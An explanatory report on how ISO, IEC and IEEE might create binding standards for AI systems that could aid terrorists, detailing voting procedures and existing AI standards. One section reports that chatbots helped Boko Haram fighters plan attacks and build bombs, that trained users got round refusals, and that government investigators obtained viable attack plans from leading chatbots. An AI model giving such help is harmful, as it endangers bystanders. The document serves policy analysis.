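# Binding international technical standards for AI systems that could help terrorists: ISO, IEC and IEEE

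## Technical standards, binding rules and AI that could help terrorists

A technical standard is a document, agreed by consensus in a recognised body, that sets requirements or guidance for a product, process or service. For example, standards cover the size of shipping containers and how hospital monitors protect patients from electric shock. Three organisations write many of the international standards that matter for computing: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). None of them can pass laws, so companies follow their standards voluntarily unless a statute, treaty or contract requires them to.

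Reports of terrorists using chatbots have made AI systems that could help people carry out attacks a possible new subject for ISO, IEC and IEEE standards. Drafters would have to decide which kinds of help are dangerous, how to test for them and what developers must do about them. Governments would then have to make the standard compulsory, because the developers who most need to follow it are the most likely to ignore a voluntary one.

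### Who the three bodies are

ISO and IEC are both based in Geneva. Their members are national bodies, one organisation per country, each of which casts its country's vote. ISO's British member is BSI, a private company with a royal charter; its American member is ANSI, a private non-profit; and its Chinese member is a government agency. IEC, the older of the two, covers electrical and electronic technology, while ISO covers nearly everything else. Computing falls between them, so they run a joint committee for it, JTC 1, which has a subcommittee on artificial intelligence called SC 42. Companies have no vote, so a company that wants to shape an ISO or IEC text works through its national body.

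IEEE is a US-based professional association of engineers, which people join as individuals. Its standards arm wrote the specifications behind Wi-Fi. Individual experts vote on the draft in some projects, and companies, universities and agencies vote as organisations in others, but countries have no vote.

An ISO or IEC standard on terrorism would come with the approval of national bodies, which would make it easier for a government to write into law, but rival states could also object to it. At IEEE, an AI company could vote in its own name, and the finished standard would have no state's endorsement.

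### "Shall" in a standard and "must" in the law

In technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Suppose a future standard contained the sentence "the developer shall test the model for help with chemical weapons before release". A developer that skipped the test could not truthfully claim to conform to the standard, but it would not have broken the law, and no authority could fine it based on that sentence alone. The requirement binds only developers that claim to conform.

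The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are rules on products or processes that the law makes compulsory. A standard and a technical regulation can have identical wording.

British policy on made-to-order DNA shows how a government can keep guidance voluntary while reserving the option to make it binding. Guidance from October 2024 recommends that suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids screen their customers and orders. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the government describes the guidance as voluntary and says that making it mandatory remains an option. If ministers made it mandatory, the recommended checks could stay the same, but the consequences of skipping them would change.

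A voluntary text can acquire force in several ways:

- A legislature or regulator can copy a standard into law, or cite it there, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. American states and cities do this with the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association writes.
- States can agree in a treaty to apply a standard. The treaty binds the states, and they usually still have to pass rules that bind companies.
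- A buyer can put the standard into a contract. A supplier that promised to meet it and then does not is in breach of contract, whatever the statute book contains.
- A government can refuse to buy from suppliers that do not meet it. Procurement rules of this kind leave a company free to ignore the standard, at the price of losing the government as a customer.
- A court can use the standard as evidence in a liability case. If someone sues a developer for carelessness, a judge may ask what a careful developer would have done, and a published standard is a handy answer.

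Ways of making a standard binding differ a good deal in reach. Contracts and procurement rules work only on companies that want the deal. They do little about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the person who downloads one may never have dealt with the developer. Liability applies only after the harm, and after an attack that kills many people it is too late to find out what the standard of care was. Statutes and treaties reach further, but they need governments to act.

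### The kinds of help at issue

The useful measure of an AI system's help is uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with the system than with the resources they would otherwise have. A chatbot gives little uplift if it repeats what a library book already explains, but it may give a great deal if it finds the mistake in a novice's plan. Measuring that difference is a separate problem. A terrorism-enabling capability is an ability of an AI system that would materially help a non-state attacker plan or carry out mass-casualty or similarly grave violence.

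Five categories of help come up repeatedly. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Explosives are often a separate category because they are far more common in actual attacks. The other three are cyberattacks, attack planning (reconnaissance, choice of target and tactics), and propaganda and recruitment.

Propaganda fits the definition least well. *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes a video that Islamic State supporters released after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue, featuring an AI-generated news anchor in helmet and combat fatigues. Such a video may win recruits, but it does not help anyone build or aim a weapon, and it relies only on the ordinary ability to make video. A standard that treated every such ability as terrorism-enabling would cover most of the AI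 industry. A narrower category also makes it easier to tell which systems have the dangerous ability.

### What terrorists have done with AI

Until recently, there was little public evidence of terrorists using AI. Koithara, writing in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, described a report by the United Nations' counter-terrorism and crime research bodies that listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, deepfake propaganda and terrorist financing as likely uses of AI. No confirmed case of AI use in a terrorist attack had emerged. Koithara dates the report to May 2025, but the two bodies first issued a report under that title in 2021, so the finding may predate 2025.

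The most detailed evidence since then comes from one researcher, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and its offshoot, the Islamic State's West Africa Province. Cambridge published the study on 10 July 2026, and *The New York Times* reported on the subject the same day. The 27 interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command. They described AI as a go-to tool for solving problems. When trenches around military bases held up their attacks, commanders asked AI how to cross them.

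ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* contrasts earlier evidence, which was mainly about propaganda and recruitment, with these fighters' accounts of using AI at every stage of an operation, from preparation to the review afterwards, including to build bombs and repair weapons. The German broadcaster DW reported that the systems they named included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that they mentioned Chinese chatbots too. This bears on the choice between a national rule and an international one, because if only the United States had required its developers to refuse such requests, the same fighters could still have used the Chinese chatbots.

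The safeguards partly worked, but former members told Juelich that trained users could get round some of them. According to a press extract on the link blog skybrian-links, apparently from the *Times* article, a group tested chatbots with prompts of this kind and found that they fully refused 57 percent of the time. The chatbots declined about 80 percent of the prompts on explosives but only about a third of those on improvised chemical weapons. The extract also says that analysts and US officials think AI is unlikely to transform terrorism overnight, because terrorist organisations tend to adopt technology cautiously and selectively.

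Security services have also reported attempts. On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual account of threats to the country. MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). McCallum spoke carefully of "terrorists seeking to exploit AI", as quoted in Adler's *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (2026). His greatest worry was terrorists developing biological weapons or even new pathogens. CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) adds that this had not yet happened, and that McCallum feared a "capability uplift" for relatively unsophisticated attackers if governments did not put effective guardrails in place.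 MI5 now hosts an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

Lone attackers have also used AI, but have gained less from it. In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, in southern Finland, after writing a manifesto with the help of ChatGPT, DW reported. Nothing in DW's report suggests that the chatbot helped with the stabbing itself.

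### Attempted use and demonstrated effect

There is now fairly good evidence that terrorists have tried to use AI, but the evidence that AI has made an attack possible or worse is weak. These two findings are easily confused with each other and with a third, that AI can produce something dangerous.

The Boko Haram interviews are accounts by former members, and an outsider cannot easily check the prompts and answers they remember. Their involvement ended in 2024, so they were describing models much weaker than those of late 2026. Chow also reports that foreign operatives trained them to use the chatbots, and those operatives may well have taught them other things. Nobody can rerun the attacks without the AI. The editor's note to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, credits AI with making the group "more deadly". The fighters may well believe that, and they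 may be right, but interviews are better evidence of what people did than of how much difference it made.

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that some former members of the group were open to mass-casualty weapons, but that its use of AI remained conventional.

On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that in tests ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. Juelich opens her December article with this result. It is a serious finding about safeguards, but the investigators did not carry out any attacks, and an attacker with a plan that reads as viable would still have to find the materials and do the work.

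Anthropic, the developer of Claude, flagged five instances between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used the model for biological work with potential weapons applications. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic did not claim these people intended harm. Vaccine research can look much the same as weapons research to an outside observer.

The most serious category of help has the fewest known cases, and the best-documented cases involve conventional weapons. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, treat the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI as still to come, and offer nine falsifiable predictions about how it may happen. They note that developers and government testing institutes in Britain and the United States already regard such an attack as a credible concern. FAR.AI, an AI safety research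 organisation, brought together UN officials, AI developers and counter-terrorism experts to discuss the same concern at a side event of the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Its page on the event, *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), cites the *Times* report for the statement that terrorists increasingly use language models "to scale up weapons development and attack planning". "Scale up" is stronger than the public evidence so far. However, waiting for better evidence is risky when that evidence would be a successful biological attack.

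### The proposal to govern AI through standards

The idea of using international standards for this sort of purpose goes back to Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, though Cihon did not claim to be the first to think of it. ISO and IEEE were already working on AI standards aimed at market efficiency and ethics, and Cihon argued that this work could also serve safety.

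The argument starts from competition between countries and is not specific to terrorism. If governments use light rules to attract the AI industry, regulation may fall towards the weakest level any of them offers. A new world regulator would be hard to create, but standards bodies already exist and know how to bring experts to agreement. Cihon credits them with spreading cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. Standards could specify products, such as a system that fails safely, or processes, such as the precautions a laboratory takes during research. By publicly committing to a standard, a laboratory would also show competitors something about its practices without exposing its work. Agreement on definitions and measurements can make firmer agreements easier to reach later, as Cihon thinks it did with nuclear test bans and the protection of the ozone layer.

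One objection is that standards make an industry more efficient, so they might speed up the AI race they are meant to calm. Cihon accepted that efficiency would draw more money into research, but answered that enforced safety standards and greater trust among developers could offset the pressure. That answer depends largely on enforcement. Cihon called standards "nominally voluntary" and looked to other institutions to enforce them through treaties, national mandates, government purchasing and market pressure.

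Cihon acknowledged that market pressure would not always be enough. Buyers push suppliers towards standards that improve what they buy, but they have little reason to pay for precautions in basic research, which is far from any sale. They also have little reason to pay for protection against terrorist misuse, because it mostly protects bystanders who don't use the product. In 2019, the leading AI laboratories that shared these concerns were also "conspicuously absent" from standards work. A standard against terrorist misuse therefore needs legal force more than most standards do.

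As of December 2026, no known ISO, IEC or IEEE standard binds developers to test AI systems for help they could give terrorists, or to limit that help. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act place duties on developers of the most capable models, but those duties come from the statute itself, not from a technical standard. Governments have found it difficult to agree even on the wording of a political statement. On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council met and was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the talks beforehand had reportedly been tense, partly over which groups to name and partly over the new language on technology.

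## How ISO, IEC and IEEE write, approve and revise a standard

A standard on AI systems that could help terrorists would probably take two or three years to write at ISO and IEC, and IEEE gives its groups up to four. ISO and IEC share a rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. Until autumn 2026, committees also had to consult separate supplements for ISO, for IEC and for JTC 1, their joint committee on computing. ISO/IEC (2026) merged the rulebook and supplements into one edition, which took effect on 5 October (ISO, 2026). SC 42, the subcommittee on AI, therefore follows the same steps as committees in other fields.

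### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

Any national body can propose a new standard. So can another committee, the management boards and chief executives of ISO and IEC, and some international organisations in formal liaison with the committee. An AI company or a security service would have to persuade one of these to propose a standard.

The committee's P-members, the national bodies that take part in its work and must vote, then decide whether to start the project. Every national body can vote in the later ballots.

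| Stage | What happens | How the decision falls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to begin | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and experts from at least five of them (four in committees of 16 or fewer) | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Working draft | A working group writes the text | Consensus in the group | No fixed period |
| Committee draft | Members send comments | The chair judges whether there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks |
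| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final approval | All national bodies vote on the finished text | Same as at enquiry | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Head office corrects errors and publishes | No vote | Within 6 weeks |

A project with plenty of votes can still fail if too few countries provide experts. Ohde (2026), who represents Japan on ISO's technical management board, reports in *第96回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告* that the board refused in June 2026 to make an exception for a proposal on the safety of die-casting machines, which had too few countries taking part. The main manufacturers are in China, Germany, Italy and Japan, but few of those countries had promised experts. A proposal on terrorism would need at least five countries to provide people who understand both AI and,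 say, biological weapons, and such people are scarce.

National bodies appoint the experts in a working group, but the experts serve in a personal capacity. Once they have agreed on a draft, the committee's members comment on it and the chair judges whether there is consensus. For ISO and IEC, consensus means that the participants broadly agree and that no important interest group keeps up "sustained opposition" on a matter of substance. A country that keeps objecting has no veto, but it has a right to a hearing, and the chair must try in good faith to resolve its objection. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating members (P-members) can settle it. The chair can skip this committee stage when the experts already agree.

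Enquiry is the first vote on the text itself. A draft that passes without needing technical changes goes straight to publication. If the comments lead to technical changes, the chair sends the revised text either to final approval or to a second enquiry of eight weeks. At final approval, nobody can change the substance, and countries can only accept, reject or abstain.

A project must reach final approval within 36 months of entering the work programme. If it misses the deadline, head office cancels it automatically, unless the committee has obtained the one extension allowed, of up to a year. Time that laboratories spend comparing their results on a proposed test does not count towards the limit. That would matter for AI, because a committee could hardly require a test of dangerous capabilities before several laboratories had tried it.

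### How a draft passes or fails

Suppose that 33 P-members vote at enquiry, 23 in favour and 10 against, and that five other national bodies also vote in favour. Support among the P-members is 23 out of 33, or 69.7 percent, which is enough. But the draft fails because 10 of all 38 votes, or 26.3 percent, are negative, just over the limit of a quarter.

A change of one or two votes would reverse this result. ISO and IEC don't count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments. If one of the ten opponents had abstained or given no technical comments, 9 of 37 votes would count as negative (24.3 percent) and the draft would pass. It would also pass if two more national bodies from outside the committee voted in favour, since 10 of 40 is exactly a quarter. Supporters of a terrorism standard would therefore have good reason to seek votes from countries that played no part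 in drafting it. Opponents would need technical arguments, and distrust of the country behind the proposal does not count as one. If it is unclear whether a comment is technical, the committee's manager discusses it with the national body, and the management board handles any remaining dispute.

When two committees wrote a standard together, the old practice was to count only the lead committee's P-members towards the two-thirds test. Ohde reports that ISO's board decided in June to count the P-members of every committee involved, with one vote per country. SC 42 might well want to work with SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee on information security. If SC 42 led the project, the votes of countries that belong only to SC 27 would count towards the test under the new rule.

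### The IEEE procedure

A standard at the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) starts with a project authorisation request. The *Standards Board Operations Manual* gives a new working group six months from its first meeting to submit one, with one possible six-month extension. A committee called NesCom examines the request and the Standards Board approves it. The group then has four years to finish the standard, and the board can extend this deadline.

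When the draft is ready, IEEE invites interested parties to join a balloting group, made up of either individuals or organisations. Those who join pay a fee unless their membership covers it. Each voter belongs to an interest category, such as producer or user, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days. It passes only if at least 75 percent of the group return a ballot, fewer than 30 percent of the returned ballots are abstentions, and at least 75 percent of those voting for or against approve. As at ISO and IEC, a vote against counts only if it comes with comments.

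Suppose 80 members of a group of 100 return a ballot, with 52 approving, 16 voting against with comments and 12 abstaining. The return rate is 80 percent and the abstention rate is 15 percent. Approval is 52 of the 68 votes for or against, or 76.5 percent, so the draft passes. If two of the supporters had voted against, approval would have been 73.5 percent and the draft would have failed.

The group must try to resolve the objections. It then sends any substantive changes and any unresolved objections back to the voters for at least ten more days. Meanwhile, anyone may buy the draft and comment on it during a 60-day public review. According to IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a second committee, RevCom, then checks whether the group followed the procedures and reached consensus, so it does not rewrite the technical content. Final approval requires the votes of at least 75 percent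 of the Standards Board members present, under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*.

### Faster routes

ISO and IEC also publish documents that need less agreement than a full international standard. A technical specification is meant for subjects still under development, which describes AI misuse well. It may contain requirements, and it skips the enquiry stage. It passes in an eight-week ballot if two-thirds of the P-members voting support it, and the quarter rule does not apply. The draft in the example above, which failed by 23 votes to 10, would have passed as a technical specification. The Directives list publishing a technical specification as one option after a failed enquiry.

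A publicly available specification needs only a simple majority of the P-members voting, again in an eight-week ballot. Committees can use it when there is an urgent market need, either to publish their own text or to adopt one that another organisation has already published. If they are adopting a text, the chair can start the ballot without a prior vote. This is probably the quickest way to publish a text under the ISO and IEC names. The committee must convert the specification into another kind of document within six years, or the specification lapses.

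Committees used to turn outside documents into full international standards through a procedure known as the fast track. In October 2026, ISO and IEC replaced it with a single adoption process. The committee holds a four-week ballot on whether to begin, and if a two-thirds majority approves, the document goes directly to the 12-week enquiry vote. If the comments show that the text needs immediate changes, the adoption ends, unless the originator agreed beforehand to move the document to the ordinary route. A consortium of AI developers could use this process for a text it had written itself, and the countries voting would have to accept or reject the text as written.

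IEEE has trial-use standards, which last at most three years. They are useful for new technology, or when a group cannot resolve a large number of objections. They still go through the ordinary ballot, so they save little time.

### Choosing a body

Most of the time it takes to produce a standard goes into drafting, where neither IEEE nor the ISO and IEC process has an obvious advantage. The formal steps are faster at IEEE, at least on paper. Voting and comment periods at ISO and IEC total 38 weeks if each stage takes its normal length. The minimum waiting periods at IEEE total about 24 weeks, including one repeat ballot and the deadlines for sending papers to the board.

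Experts can join more easily at IEEE, where an engineer who tests AI models can enter a working group without asking a national body. At ISO and IEC the same engineer needs a nomination. Nominations also help governments take part, because a country that wants its weapons laboratory involved can have its national body send someone, and the country's vote will help decide whether the standard is approved. At IEEE a government agency may join a ballot of organisations, but its vote counts the same as any company's.

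IEEE is also more open to the public. This is less of an advantage than usual for these standards, because details about weapons don't belong in a draft that anyone can buy.

Governments give ISO and IEC more recognition than IEEE. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, and WTO members have agreed principles for which standards qualify, including openness, transparency and consensus. IEEE can argue that its standards qualify too, but the European Union's regulation on standardisation names only ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as international standardisation bodies. IEEE can also hold a ballot of organisations with as few as five voters, which would be a weak basis for a law on terrorism.

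For a standard meant to become compulsory, this recognition matters more than finishing a few months sooner. IEEE would still be a good place to write a first version, since it lets other bodies adopt its standards by agreement. SC 42 could then submit the text to national bodies. A new committee on AI misuse looks less promising. According to Ohde, ISO's board in June rejected new committees that Iran and China had proposed on other subjects, and planned to give the work to existing committees if ISO's members agreed.

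### Who takes part, and who can block

The process depends on subject experts taking part, which is doubtful for terrorism. SC 42 had more than 80 liaisons with other committees and organisations in November 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The outside partners it added between 2021 and 2023 included UNESCO, a European body for aviation equipment and an association for small businesses, but no security service or weapons laboratory. The Directives require liaison organisations to be multinational, which rules out national agencies such as Britain's MI5. MI5 staff could take part only through the British national body, and secrecy rules might keep them from saying much. SC 42 does have an established link with SC 27, the information security committee. It set up a group to work with SC 27 in 2019 and renewed it at five consecutive meetings from 2021 to 2023. But expertise in protecting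 computer networks is of limited help in judging whether a chatbot's advice on a pathogen is dangerous.

Poorer countries are largely missing from the leadership. People from high-income countries held 15 of the 17 posts that ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed in SC 42 and its working groups, and people from China and South Africa held the other two. Nigeria, where Boko Haram fighters have described using chatbots to plan attacks, held none. Meetings are free to attend and should offer remote access, but national bodies still have to pay for travel and find experts who have time. A P-member that fails to vote gets a reminder, and if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks, it drops to observer status for at least a year. It can avoid this by abstaining. A country with few AI specialists may reasonably choose to observe, but it will then vote at the end on a text that others have shaped.

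AI companies employ many of the people who know how to test the most capable models, and they can afford to send them to meetings for years. ISO has extended its conflict-of-interest policy to technical committees, so participants will have to declare their interests at the start of every meeting. Ohde notes that having an interest, or speaking for one while seeking consensus, is not in itself a conflict. Otherwise ISO and IEC mostly leave the balancing of interests to national bodies, which must take account of all relevant interests in their country.

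IEEE SA goes further by requiring participants to disclose their employer and other affiliations, and by barring an organisation that votes from paying for another voter in order to sway the result. The limit of one-third per category stops AI developers from passing a standard on their own, but they could still block one. If developers made up a third of the group and all voted against with comments, approval could reach only about 67 percent, below the 75 percent needed.

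Countries can also block a standard. In the ISO and IEC example, ten national bodies were enough to defeat a draft that had 28 votes in favor. An American chairs SC 42 and a Chinese expert leads one of its working groups. The rules require both to set aside their national positions, but the delegations that vote can follow their own countries' positions. A group of states could plausibly oppose a terrorism standard because they expect it to burden their own developers, or because they disagree about who counts as a terrorist. The standard can avoid the second dispute by describing the dangerous help and not the people who might ask for it.

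Countries do not vote in IEEE, but it is a New York corporation and has to obey American law. In May 2019, after the United States put the Chinese company Huawei under export restrictions, IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing journal papers. It lifted the ban within days and had never excluded them from standards meetings, but Chinese engineers had reason to wonder what IEEE would do if the United States imposed further restrictions.

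Once a proposal has passed, countries that oppose it have limited recourse. In February 2026, Australia and Canada appealed against a planned ISO guideline on managing risks and opportunities because they thought it overlapped with an existing standard. The board let the work continue because the proposal had won its ballot, but told the working group to address the comments about overlap. The board said that an appeal considers whether the objection has sufficient grounds, while the committee judges the proposal's merits.

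### Consensus and weak wording

The rules require committees to make every attempt to resolve negative votes. Often the easiest way is to weaken the sentence that drew the objection. Changing "The developer shall test the model before release" to "should test" removes the objection, but it also turns the requirement into a recommendation. A committee can also add options for countries whose laws or markets differ. The Directives limit these to a minority of the requirements, but one badly placed option in a safety standard could let a developer avoid the main test.

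There are reasonable arguments for consensus. The ISO/IEC Directives treat it as necessary for standards that will be "accepted and widely used", and wide use is very important here because attackers can switch to chatbots from developers that ignore the standard. Consensus also does not require unanimity. A chair who has tried to resolve an objection can move on, and a draft can pass a formal vote with up to a quarter of the votes against it. A government can still demand more in its own law than a modest international standard does.

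This defence is stronger for compatibility standards than for safety standards. Almost any agreement on the shape of a plug is better than none, because the benefit comes from everyone using the same shape. A safety standard has to require something that developers would not otherwise do. If national bodies can agree only on a recommendation to consider the risk of terrorism, wide adoption will achieve very little, and a technical specification with real requirements and a smaller majority behind it would be better.

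### Keeping up with AI

SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001, its standard on how organisations manage AI, in October 2020. ISO and IEC published it just over three years later, in December 2023. In that time, ChatGPT came out and the field changed greatly.

The pace has since increased. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, in March 2025, frontier models could solve almost none of it. Chollet et al.'s *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent that May. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2, released that December, scored more than 50 percent. The test does not measure help with weapons. But less than nine months passed between its launch and that score, about as long as the 38 weeks that ISO and IEC need for their normal comment and voting periods, not counting time for writing. If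 the first draft of a standard named a particular test, that test could well be too easy for every leading model by the time the standard was published.

AI tools may speed up drafting, and ISO and IEC have issued guidance to committees on using them. The tools will do little to shorten the voting periods, which exist so that people in each country can consult one another.

Revision is also slow. From May 2027, each ISO document will have a stability date, until which the committee expects to leave it unchanged. This date can be up to five years away for a first edition, and the committee can add up to 12 more years each time it confirms the document. A full IEEE standard has a life of ten years. These are upper limits, and an ISO or IEC committee can choose an earlier date or start a revision at any time. The revision does not need another ballot on whether to begin new work, but it still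 goes through enquiry, so even a small change to a requirement takes at least 12 weeks of voting. Corrections are quicker, but the rules allow them only for mistakes, not for updating outdated information. A committee can also issue a clarification within four weeks of accepting a request, but it cannot use one to change a requirement.

Two provisions that committees rarely need for ordinary products are the most useful for AI. If a document will need frequent changes, the management board can appoint a maintenance agency and authorise it to make certain updates. Alternatively, the committee can publish the standard as a database, which has its own procedure for changes. A standard on AI and terrorism could use either provision to update some parts more often than others. The duty to test a model before release might stay valid for a decade, while the list of accepted tests could need replacing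 several times a year.

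## What existing standards and drafts already cover

Anyone proposing a new ISO or IEC standard should first check whether it overlaps with existing ones. Australia and Canada gave overlap as the reason for their appeal in February 2026. A standard on AI and terrorism would overlap little with existing AI standards, which deal mostly with systems that malfunction, for example by misreading an image or treating some job applicants unfairly. It would cover the misuse of systems that work properly, such as a chatbot that helps someone build a weapon.

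### Management, risk and safety

ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the best-known AI standard, and companies can be certified to it. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, decide how much risk it will accept, assess its risks and choose how to treat them. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. It must also use internal audits and management reviews to check whether these arrangements work.

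A company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 without ever testing its AI system for CBRN uplift. Suppose the developer of a powerful chatbot wants a certificate. Its staff enter "help with biological weapons" in the risk register, judge the risk very low because the model usually refuses such requests, and record that the company accepts it. Nobody has measured whether the model would help a novice. A good auditor would find this reasoning weak and ask for evidence, but the standard doesn't specify a test the company must run or a level of risk it must not exceed.

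The standard is still useful because a company that conforms to it has people responsible for AI risk, records that an inspector can read and a procedure for correcting failures. A standard on terrorist misuse of AI could build on these and add the missing tests.

ISO/IEC 23894 contains only recommendations for managing AI risk. It adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guideline on risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks and keeps them under review. The common sources of AI risk it lists, such as opaque models and a high level of automation, are mostly reasons a system might fail.

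The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argues that conventional risk management may not be adequate for the most severe risks, partly because developers must prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats conventional risk management as a useful framework for identifying, analysing and mitigating safety risks. Both views can be right, because the steps apply well enough to terrorism, but companies usually estimate how likely a harm is from past incidents, and there has been no known biological attack using AI.

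ISO/IEC Guide 51 is written for people who draft standards, not for companies. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Drafters should consider a product's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, and reduce the risk until it is tolerable. They should prefer a safer design to protective devices, and protective devices to warnings. For an AI model, a safer design might mean leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and a filter on its answers would be a protective device. Warnings would not help here, because a terrorist wants the harm they describe.

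Under Guide 51, misuse is foreseeable if it results from "readily predictable human behaviour". The usual examples are children and careless users. Supporters of a terrorism standard could argue that terrorists' use of chatbots is now predictable too, since former Boko Haram members have described it. Opponents could argue that deliberate crime is a security issue rather than a product safety issue. The supporters have the better argument, but Guide 51 does not settle the question, and nobody can enforce it against a developer.

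### Singapore's testing draft

ISO/IEC 42119-8, which comes from Singapore, is the ISO and IEC project closest to a test of dangerous capabilities. It covers benchmarking, in which testers give models a fixed set of tasks and score the answers, and red teaming, in which they try to provoke harmful behaviour. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, presents it as the first international standard of its kind and emphasises reproducible and comparable results. Comparability would matter a great deal for a binding rule, because a government that relies on a foreign laboratory's test needs some assurance that its own laboratory would have reached a similar result.

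The project is moving slowly. According to ISO, the vote on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, ten months before Singapore's announcement. In June 2026 ISO still listed the project at the first step after approval, although a working group had prepared a draft. The result will be a technical specification, which is quicker to approve than a full international standard, but it builds on two documents that were also unfinished, one on red teaming and one on evaluating language systems.

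The draft ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers systems that take text and return text, which includes ordinary chatbots but excludes image and voice systems, and perhaps also AI agents that operate software or laboratory equipment. It deals with "quality assessment" of these systems, which includes safety. MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium that contributes to the draft, says it addresses what makes a benchmark useful. Testers could apply such a method to weapons questions as easily as to other subjects, but the scope does not require them to, and it sets no result at which a developer would have to act. A terrorism standard could cite the draft for the method and specify the subject and the threshold itself.

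The rest of SC 42's programme is further from the subject. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, already published, deals with robustness, bias, data quality and test records. About 90 entries appeared on the list of SC 42's standards and projects that ISO published in June 2026, and none of the titles mentions weapons, terrorism or misuse. Three of the drafts could still help:

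- ISO/IEC 42102, which had reached the enquiry vote, sets out a framework for describing what AI systems can do.
- ISO/IEC 25568 will offer guidance on the risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content.
- ISO/IEC 25870 will list the information that belongs in a report of an AI incident. If it included attempted weapons misuse, developers in different countries could report such attempts in the same form.

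### IEEE's standards and projects

IEEE 7000, the best-known IEEE standard on AI ethics, describes how engineers can consider ethical values when designing a system. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it prescribes a process and lets the organisation decide what to test.

On 21 September 2023 IEEE authorised three projects that come closer to the subject. The first, P3395, is a standard on safeguards for AI models. The *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques* lists malicious use first among the risks it addresses, followed by an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. It is meant to provide definitions and a strategy for reducing these risks, but it will describe the applications only "in general". The group has until 2027 to finish under the usual four-year limit. The second project is about evaluating large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots,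 and the third is about defining and evaluating AI risk and safety.

By contrast, a newer IEEE project, authorised in February 2026, is for a standard on the safe and reliable deployment of conversational AI, and its scope expressly excludes users who want to commit crimes, including cyberattacks and making weapons. There is a case for this exclusion, since many companies that deploy a chatbot have bought the model from someone else and are in no position to test it for dangerous knowledge. But a company could conform fully to the finished standard while its chatbot helped terrorists, and customers may not read the scope closely enough to notice.

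### The American project on frontier AI

INCITS 594202x is the only project of a recognised standards body known to focus on severe risks from the most capable models. The "202x" in its name is a placeholder for the year of publication. INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, develops American standards under accreditation from ANSI, the US member of ISO. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited participants in June and described a framework for the whole of risk management. It names risks to public safety and security, including advanced cybersecurity and biological threats. Help with conventional bombs, which features in the best-documented cases of terrorists using AI, does not obviously fall within this scope.

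AI developers are closely involved. ANSI quotes Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI, and Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, about the project. In July Meserole was due to moderate a session on the subject at ANSI's annual summit, with speakers from Microsoft, the University of California, Berkeley, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency.

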